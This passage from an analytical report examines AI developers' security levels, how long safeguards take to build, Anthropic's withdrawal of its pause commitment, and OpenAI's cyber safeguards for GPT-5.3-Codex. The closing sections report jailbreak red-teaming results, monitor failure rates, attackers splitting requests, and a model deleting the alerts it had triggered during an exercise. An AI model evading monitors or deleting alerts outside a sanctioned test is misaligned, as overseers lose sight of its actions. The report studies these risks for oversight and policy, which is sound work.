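| Staff and insider threats | 4 | Vetting and continuous monitoring |
| Buildings and emissions | 3 | Construction |
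| Device identity and approved software | 2 | Chips that can prove what they are, testing of all code |

The number of controls is a poor measure of the work they require. Ten of the 14 controls on suppliers mostly refer to existing US government guidance, while the three on buildings could require a developer to construct new buildings.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating its own research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A model that could automate this research would be extremely valuable to a rival state. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

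They want developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, but do not expect every developer to adopt it immediately. In the formula, *b* − *p*, the work left when managers decide, should therefore be no more than about 183 days. The rest must come earlier, because nobody can add a shielded building or a redesigned chip at short notice.

Work starting in March 2026 would have 33 months until the end of 2028, or 45 months until the end of 2029. Both are shorter than RAND's illustrative five years, so the target is realistic only if the work goes faster or developers had already done a good part of it.

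### What sets the pace

Chips are probably the hardest part to speed up. Under the draft, the accelerators that run a model must protect its weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. They must store their own secret keys, encrypt everything they send to one another, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Chip makers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation of chips.

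AI developers also cannot solve this by hiring more security engineers, because another company does the work. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still fell short. For example, memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial security designs generally do not cover physical attacks. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Developers might shorten the wait by running only combinations of operations that they have verified cannot leak data, but this would complicate their software.

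Preparing the buildings is slow because the rooms need specialized construction. The draft requires a developer to put every computer with network access to the protected weights in a "Red Zone", a room based on US government standards for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and builders may include windows only where safety codes require them. The room must also block radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. The draft calls for a second shield around systems that process the weights, with 100 decibels of attenuation, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

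Offices where researchers use the protected network, such as one in San Francisco, need a Red Zone just as data centres do, without wireless devices or video calls. Builders should include the radio shielding from the start as far as is practical, so a developer already planning a data centre has a good opportunity to add it. Converting a data centre full of running chips would probably be much more disruptive.

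Limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic had begun to use for ASL-3, are quicker to install but change how people do research. The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas where hardware lets only a small amount of data out. RAND suggests a similar arrangement as one option for SL3, with each researcher limited to 1 gigabyte of output per month and at most 50 accounts.

Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight. RAND warns that a thief might settle for a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, which would take up 250 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte per account per month, one dishonest researcher would need 250 months, or more than 20 years, to remove that copy. An attacker who took over all 50 accounts would need five months. In a stricter example from RAND, less than 1% of the weights can leave each year. For this model, that limit is 10 gigabytes a year in total,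 or about 17 megabytes per researcher per month if 50 people share it equally.

Many researchers would need new tools to work within that limit. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings is designed for full access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, where all code must first be tested and approved. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and staff must carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. A developer that trains one model across several sites might have to change its methods completely or build one much larger site.

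Staffing takes time too. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in a Red Zone at all times. With 40-hour weeks, this requires 8.4 full-time employees per site, before allowing for holidays or illness. The people on duty must also escort everyone without that clearance. The company must first interview these employees and their referees. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is sufficient against states and suggest that developers may need government help, possibly including new legal powers.

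### Where the leading developers stand

Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claim to have reached one of RAND's security levels. RAND meant the levels as a rough guide, not a complete standard. More formal versions were still in preparation in summer 2026. For a July workshop on AI data centres, the US standards agency NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a security framework from CAISI.

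The companies' 2025 statements covered only the lower part of RAND's scale. Google claimed SL2, and OpenAI did not say whether its controls met its own High standard. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered most of the attackers in SL3, but in May 2025 it left out some insiders who belong at that level. None of the three claimed in these statements to be secure against a state that specifically targeted it.

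Outside accounts are mostly less favourable. In 2024, RAND wrote that frontier developers had not yet fully carried out its eight priorities. In May 2025, the speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although developers would probably restrict them to data centres over time. RAND's SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a company that allows this has not reached that level. The speaker added that companies did not publish the levels they had reached. Google made its SL2 statement less than three months later.

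Some developers had improved quickly from a low starting point. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, which apparently predates RAND's final report, the speaker says that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time employees to a few dozen people in about two years. The speaker expected it to double soon. This is encouraging, but it also shows that a company may need years just to hire the people who will do the work.

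The evidence is most conclusive for SL5, the highest level. Commercial chips did not meet the SL5 draft in March 2026, so no developer that relied on them could meet it in full. The rest of the evidence suggests that companies ranged from below SL2 to near SL3 in 2025. Developers have probably made progress since then, but a gap of two or more levels to SL5 would take more than a few months to close.

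### A threshold two years away

Suppose that a developer expects a model to cross a threshold in two years and that its policy requires SL5 from that point. The crossing is day 0, so today is day −730. As in the better case in the section on early policies, the evaluation gives a warning 184 days before the crossing. Managers take 14 days to decide, so they reach a decision on day −170.

| Plan | *b* | *p* | Ready date |
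|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year build, starting when managers decide | 1,825 | 0 | day 1,655 |
| Five-year build, starting today | 1,825 | 560 | day 1,095 |
| Three-year build, starting when managers decide | 1,095 | 0 | day 925 |
| Three-year build, starting today | 1,095 | 560 | day 365 |
| Three-year build, all but six months already done | 1,095 | 912 | day 13 |

If the developer waits for the warning, a five-year build is ready −184 + 14 + 1,825 = 1,655 days after the crossing, or about four and a half years. If it starts today, it completes 560 days of work before managers decide, and the lag falls to three years. Even a three-year build started today would be ready a year late. Only the developer that has already done most of the work when managers decide comes close to being ready on time, and to have completed 912 days of work by then, it must have started almost a year ago.

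Better evaluations would not help much here. If the warning came twice as early, at day −368, a developer that waited for it would still have a lag of 1,471 days. To avoid any lag, the developer has to start building five years before the crossing, when it can hardly know what its models will be able to do. When safeguards take this long to build, almost all of the time has to come from *p*.

A lag of several years is also much harder to manage than one of several weeks. Few companies could stop training for three years while competitors continued, so a developer facing such a long lag needs a quicker way to reduce the risk.

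### What developers can do sooner

Deleting unnecessary copies of the weights is one of the easiest steps. Engineers can remove old checkpoints and move the remaining copies to a few central systems within RAND's one-year period, and probably much sooner for a single model. RAND treats this as a prerequisite for many other controls, since a company cannot monitor copies it does not know about.

A developer can also quickly reduce the number of people with access. In its SL3 benchmark, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of its experts thought even SL3 should allow fewer people, while others considered large reductions unnecessary or impractical. Better software could reduce this conflict, because many researchers need to use or adjust a model but not to read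 its weights.

A faster and more drastic solution is to move a dangerous model to an isolated network and stop selling access to it. RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, but offline weights are easier to defend. For SL3, RAND describes a room where engineers can work freely because the computers have no outside connections and nobody can carry electronic devices in or out. Working this way is expensive and hard to extend to a large research team, but it does not require a new generation of chips.

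Isolating a model removes much of the security exposure but delays commercial use. That delay may matter less once a model's main value lies in doing research for its developer, as Thiergart and colleagues expect of the most advanced models. They also suggest that a protected model could plan experiments for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out, so much less data would have to leave the enclave.

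An isolated network in an ordinary building would still fall well short of SL5. RAND's list of attack methods includes reaching disconnected networks, reading signals that leak from equipment and bribing staff. A developer facing criminals might reasonably accept isolation as an interim measure for a year. If a major state is interested in the model, isolation should give the developer more time, but it would still have to do the slower work that SL5 requires.

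### Is an early start worth the cost?

Slower research is the most obvious drawback of tighter security. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do the most damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought that limiting outgoing data would add very useful protection with little inconvenience, while others expected it to severely harm legitimate work and bring no real benefit. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that containing an attack is expensive because computing time is lost, so a company may be tempted to keep a suspect system running.

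Developers might also waste the money they spend on SL5. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Even a sound SL5 system for model weights could leave the knowledge used to train them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. An employee can reveal some of this knowledge in a brief conversation, so isolating the weights will not stop a rival from learning how to train a similar model. Limits on outgoing data would also lose much of their value if dangerous models became small enough to copy quickly. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against states, so a developer could spend heavily on linking several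 sites and then find that the links are unsafe.

But attackers will probably improve while developers wait. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen less well-resourced attackers too. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so the measures needed for SL3 may become more demanding each year. If a developer calculated *b* from today's list of measures, the build may therefore take longer than planned.

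Much of the disagreement disappears if a developer prepares for SL5 without immediately working under its rules. It can agree on chip features with manufacturers, design new data centres with space for shielding, vet staff and test prototypes. It can delay the ban on interactive coding and the tightest data limits until a model needs them. This costs money but slows research relatively little, and the developer can revise the plan as it learns more.

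A company should start with the measures that are useful under most predictions. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on two of these, modern security foundations and confidential computing. Both would help against criminals even if SL5 proved unattainable. Shielded buildings are a riskier investment because they matter mainly against states, but a company that rejects them now won't have them in 2028.

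The six-month activation period is still only a target. A developer would have to rehearse the change with a real research team to find out whether people can do useful work under the new rules, preferably using a model that does not urgently need protection. Without that preparation, a company that has promised to pause until its security is ready may have to choose between waiting for years and weakening its promise. Anthropic used RAND's finding about SL5 to help justify weakening its promise in February 2026.

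## Anthropic rewrites its commitment to pause, February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had advised on the ASL-3 safeguards, led the rewrite after arguing for it inside the company for about a year.

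### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a post on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares the new version with the old policy.

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Late safeguards | Pause until they are ready | No promise to pause |
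| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Only a recommendation for the industry, set at RAND's SL4 |
| Automated AI research | A written case that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | Work towards Anthropic's own safety goals, with a written case only recommended |
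| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | Describe the model's abilities and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, no formal threshold | No mention |

Anthropic already had the ASL-3 protections, so it can keep this promise without building anything new. The promise still has some value because it stops the company from removing the classifiers when customers complain about them.

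Both policies take competitors into account. The old one started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protection. Under the new one, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, provided that the evidence is strong and the cost comparable.

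Anthropic no longer has a rule for when to pause, but in version 3.1 it added that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in some circumstances, and has written a private document about them, but he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a reliable rule. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep its remaining promises.

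If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain publicly how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve this explanation if the decision depends partly on the model adding little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for automated research and the company's freedom to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the main parts of version 3.0. Zinner's newsletter article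 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in November the policy still said Anthropic could not commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to wait

Anthropic explained the change in an announcement, and Karnofsky gave a more detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. ASL-3 proved feasible. Anthropic put the safeguards in place without help from other companies, at a cost it considers reasonable.
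2. The next level would be much harder. People generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps making the model resist their jailbreaks too.
3. Anthropic might need that level soon. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.
4. The safeguards would not be ready by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.
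5. A long pause by Anthropic alone would probably not make the world safer. Competitors would carry on, and Anthropic did not have strong enough evidence of danger to persuade them or their governments to stop.

Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic should not commit itself to such a pause in advance.

The fourth step fits the example in the previous section, where a three-year build that began two years before the crossing finished a year late. But Anthropic illustrated the difficulty with SL5, which RAND had called impossible in 2024. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Anthropic's example therefore shows that it could not have reached SL5 alone, but does not show how long SL4 would have taken.

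Even so, Karnofsky was probably right about ASL-4. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had met its ASL-3 standard only after narrowing it to exclude the employees who could most easily steal the weights. It would need a long time to become able to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing them. The fifth step is more open to dispute, and it depends on how good the evidence of danger can be.

### The zone of ambiguity

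Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use its test results to persuade governments and other developers to take precautions too. This plan needed clear results, which Anthropic mostly did not get. Its models became too good at biology for the company to argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

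The zone exists because quick tests are good evidence of safety only while models fail them. A model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses will not be much help to someone trying to make a virus. Once a model can answer them, the tests don't show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

A developer in this zone can protect its own models as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but it will find it much harder to persuade a competitor to do the same. Karnofsky now thinks he was wrong to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can't make a good case that the risk is low and can't convince others that it is high.

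Anthropic tried to shorten that period by supporting a large laboratory trial. On 24 February, Karnofsky described a well-resourced randomised controlled trial whose results were still to come. A trial that Hong and colleagues published the same month fits his description, although neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic's announcement names the study.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models and the internet or a group that could use only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

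These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups differed by one person. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, such as AI making novices five times as likely to succeed, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. On a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of about six percentage points, which would almost double the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 630 participants, four times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

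The trial also differed from the situation Anthropic worries about. The participants worked for one summer, while Anthropic assumes up to a year in its threshold. Their tasks covered only part of what making a weapon requires. The group without AI could use the internet as it was in 2025, whereas Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023.

By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody in the trial could have used. Anthropic gives this delay as one reason such studies leave the risk ambiguous. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A study that takes longer than six months will therefore mostly describe models that customers have already replaced.

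Slow trials test older models, so they may occasionally prove that a current model is dangerous but will rarely prove that one is safe. If the models of mid-2025 had clearly helped novices, those of February 2026 would presumably have helped at least as much. But the absence of a large effect in the older models is only weak evidence about the newer ones.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its thresholds for AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0.

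### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Under the old policy, fear of a pause gave staff a reason to finish safeguards on time. Anthropic now relies instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its progress publicly. It also says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it failed to meet them.

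Karnofsky expects this to work fairly well. He thinks the old policy motivated people mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew its leaders had publicly declared a goal, and nobody wanted to be the person who made the company miss it. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can still provide much of that pressure, and that people work harder towards goals they can achieve. He admits that the threat of having to stop training was a stronger incentive.

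Anthropic had met at least three of its goals by October 2026. By 2 April, it had launched what it calls moonshot research projects, which look for unconventional ways to reach very high levels of security, and had finished an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. These were modest achievements. A company can launch a research project in a few weeks and still be years from a result, so Anthropic sensibly replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

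Anthropic's third, more demanding goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. It had only moderate confidence of doing this by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, 87 days early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run from April to September. This could shorten the lag for later safeguards, because Anthropic would not have to wait for outsiders to find flaws in its classifiers. However, Anthropic judged the comparison itself and made it only for biological weapons.

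Risk Reports replace another part of the old policy, the public argument that the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months. Each must describe how models could cause harm, what protections are in place, how much risk remains and why the company decided to continue. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. This is an important improvement because a developer may use its most dangerous model only internally.

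Anthropic decides what to leave out of the public version. It must get an outside review only if it makes significant redactions and a model is "highly capable" (roughly, able to replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security). Karnofsky would have preferred a somewhat lower bar, but he says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to those organisations.

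### The research threshold in November 2026

Under the current policy, Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress. Zinner points out that the company can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR examined this part of the report with access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

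According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate, so a company could honestly report either answer.

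On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, at least 118 days passed before the company declared it. In the formula from the first section, those days count toward *d* + *k*, the time needed to detect a crossing and decide how to respond.

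Outsiders can't check the decision properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means a Risk Report can be least transparent when the risk comes from faster research.

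The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company's policy called for continued work on the Roadmap, which included keeping central records of important development work and having AI systems search those records for signs of sabotage or theft. But twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic announced its six-week delay in training the next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution and said no security incident had caused it.

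Anthropic was using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Scripps News adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Anthropic therefore delayed a model for the sake of its safeguards nine months after it stopped promising to do so. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks is far shorter than the pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

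### A promise withdrawn before it became expensive

People value an AI company's promise to pause because pausing would set the company back. Anthropic kept its promise while the required safeguards were achievable, then withdrew it when its leaders thought they might soon need safeguards they could not build in time. Critics can reasonably ask whether the promise ever restricted the company.

The dates strengthen this objection. Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold only 259 days after version 3.0. Williams and Freund write that version 3.0 took its definition of this threshold from the highest research threshold in the old policy, where the next level of safeguards would have applied. The November declaration shows that the question of a pause would have come up within a year under the old rules, but it does not prove that they would have required one, because Anthropic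 has revised the definition since version 3.0.

Anthropic's employees had also encouraged people to rely on the promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls employees describing the policy as binding more than a dozen times. According to the commenter, employees also said that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. The commenter had warned that the company would never reach that level of security in time and would change the requirement first, but employees dismissed the warning.

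Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he stresses that the company could always revise the policy. That is true, but it is a weak answer to people who asked whether Anthropic would revise it and were told that it would not.

Williams and Freund worry that the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also expect the public to react less to a report that admits serious risk than to a company that stops work. They were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because of the new reports and Roadmap.

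One of Karnofsky's best replies is that the old rules distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have done the company great harm with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

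The November declaration supports him. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold before the evidence from existing models was conclusive, and it would have been much less likely to do so if that had meant stopping for years. But the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and it may have made the declaration because it had legal reasons to tell investors about such a risk. Zinner found the declaration in the filing but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

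Critics could also use Karnofsky's point to argue for keeping the penalty. If a company bends its judgement to avoid a penalty, Anthropic could have let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Few organisations were in a position to do this in early 2026, but METR's review later that year shows that it was becoming practical.

Karnofsky also argues that an impossible goal wastes effort. When staff tried to plan for ASL-4, they could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the deadline moved. His worry that the emphasis on protecting model weights had crowded out routine security looks reasonable, since Amodei later announced that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

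That is a good argument for setting intermediate goals, as the Roadmap does. It is a weaker argument for dropping the requirement, because safeguards that take years to build depend almost entirely on early work. The restricted clusters of November 2026 are a step towards the kind of security ASL-4 would have required, and Anthropic might have built them sooner with a firm deadline.

The competitive argument is the most important, and it is very strong for long pauses. According to Mathur, Amodei said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. All of them would probably overtake Anthropic during a three-year pause. Anthropic would lose most of its influence over how others build AI, and the most capable models would come from developers that had not paused. Karnofsky adds that some competitors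 would treat the pause as an opportunity and might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

Williams and Freund therefore think it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and break it later. The old policy contained an exception for less careful competitors, and Anthropic could have waited until it needed to use it. Karnofsky considered this but decided that staff could not work towards two incompatible plans. He also doubted that anyone would be alarmed if the company invoked the exception. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its rules before a model crossed the threshold, which is at least more honest than changing them afterwards.

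But the competitive argument doesn't justify promising no pause at all. Anthropic could have committed to a limited pause, for example 60 days whenever it reached a new threshold without the recommended safeguards, and let the board decide on any extension. A lead of a few months would survive that. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares even rose when it announced its shorter, six-week delay in November. Sixty days would not have been enough to build defences against states, but engineers could have moved a model to a restricted cluster and repaired known weaknesses. Outsiders would also have known in advance that the company would pause.

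## Cyber thresholds and restricted releases, February to July 2026

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each finished a model it considered too skilled at attacking computers to release in the usual way. Both companies could reuse technology from their biology safeguards, such as classifiers, but they needed new rules about what to block, which were much harder to write.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

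Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block most such questions and inconvenience only some biologists. In computer security, defenders do much the same work as attackers. A bank's security team might ask a model to find a weakness in the bank's website and write a program that exploits it, to prove that the weakness is real. A thief would ask for the same program, differing only in lacking the bank's permission, which the model usually can't check. A developer that blocks the whole subject stops defenders from using the model to repair flaws before attackers find them.

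OpenAI and Anthropic both divide these requests into three similar groups. Some, such as writing a computer worm, have hardly any innocent use. Others, such as checking a program for weaknesses, are routine. The difficult ones, which both companies call high-risk dual use, are in between. An example is developing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw.

A monitor has trouble telling attackers from other users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports results for a monitor that looks for harmful and high-risk requests. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were correctly flagged. The biology monitor for ChatGPT agent scored 64.7% on its own difficult examples, though the two results are only roughly comparable because the tests used different material. Low precision is also a safety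 problem, because reviewers may take longer to find a real attacker among so many false alarms.

An attacker can also divide a large operation into small requests that each look harmless, a method OpenAI considers under-studied. Developers therefore have to judge the user as well as the request, by verifying identities, following accounts over time and employing people to review suspicious cases. These checks probably take longer to set up than a classifier, and they never work perfectly.

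### GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. That level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

As with biology, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the High threshold but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests. In the most realistic one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked active defenders. Irregular, a security company, tested the model independently and found that it could not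 solve any challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It launched GPT-5.3-Codex between 67 and 96 days later, depending on the day in November. OpenAI describes the work on its cyber safeguards as a months-long effort involving many teams, so the work had probably begun before that statement or soon after.

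Paying ChatGPT customers could use the model immediately. But OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let other companies' software use the model automatically and at scale (Fortune, 2026). When the monitors detected high-risk activity, they could send the request to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

| Safeguard | Ready at launch | Unfinished |
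|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusal of clearly harmful actions | Continued refinement |
| Conversation monitor | Checks on prompts, tool use and answers | Repairs for known jailbreaks and missed cases |
| Access controls | Log-in for all users, identity checks for frequent high-risk users | Controls for full API access |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's own use | Review after the event | Monitoring that can prevent harm |
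| Tests of long-range autonomy | Substitute tests | Robust tests and a threshold |

The conversation monitor had the clearest gaps. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor's reasoning model and found six complete ones. Another group spent 2,151 hours looking for prohibited material that the monitor missed, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks and said it would fix them later. With ChatGPT agent, it had reported fixing all seven universal jailbreaks that the UK's AISI found.

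OpenAI argued that the monitor was only one layer, that jailbreaks took a lot of effort to find, and that it could still detect and ban people who used them. AISI took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which supports the claim about effort, but ten hours is not long. Within 200 attempts per request, AISI obtained prohibited answers to about 78% of the test requests. Someone who tried this on an ordinary account would risk a ban long before finishing. But OpenAI admitted that people it bans might return under new identities, so a patient attacker might use several accounts.

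OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged these safeguards sufficient, so by the company's own standard there was no lag. However, OpenAI released the model before fixing jailbreaks it already knew about. The group's judgement seems defensible for a model that might only just have crossed the threshold, but it would be much harder to accept for one that could certainly automate serious attacks.

### Did OpenAI leave out a required safeguard?

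Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California AI safety law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

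The complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging the developer's work. OpenAI wrote in its table of requirements for High cyber models that it would require these safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the next column, which describes the risk, it wrote that a model might evade the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning an ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

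OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model with both abilities. It called its wording ambiguous, promised to clarify it, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

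The critics have the better reading of the text, because OpenAI put the condition in its explanation of the risk and not in the requirement. OpenAI's interpretation fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to sabotage anything. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts it had triggered. This kind of skill would help a misaligned model avoid its monitors, though the deletion isn't evidence of misalignment because the exercise called for evading defences.

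OpenAI also required stronger evidence for autonomy than for cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own interpretation.

Those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but it reviewed that use only afterwards. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been enough for the formal report its framework requires on safeguards for internal use. On the critics' reading, OpenAI therefore had a safeguard lag, and its clarification removed the requirement while the safeguard was still unfinished. Anthropic had done something similar when it narrowed its security standard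 eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The complaint's claim that OpenAI also broke the law is a separate matter and only an allegation. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported in an article about rogue OpenAI models that some experts again doubted whether the company had properly put the same safeguards in place.

### Claude Mythos Preview

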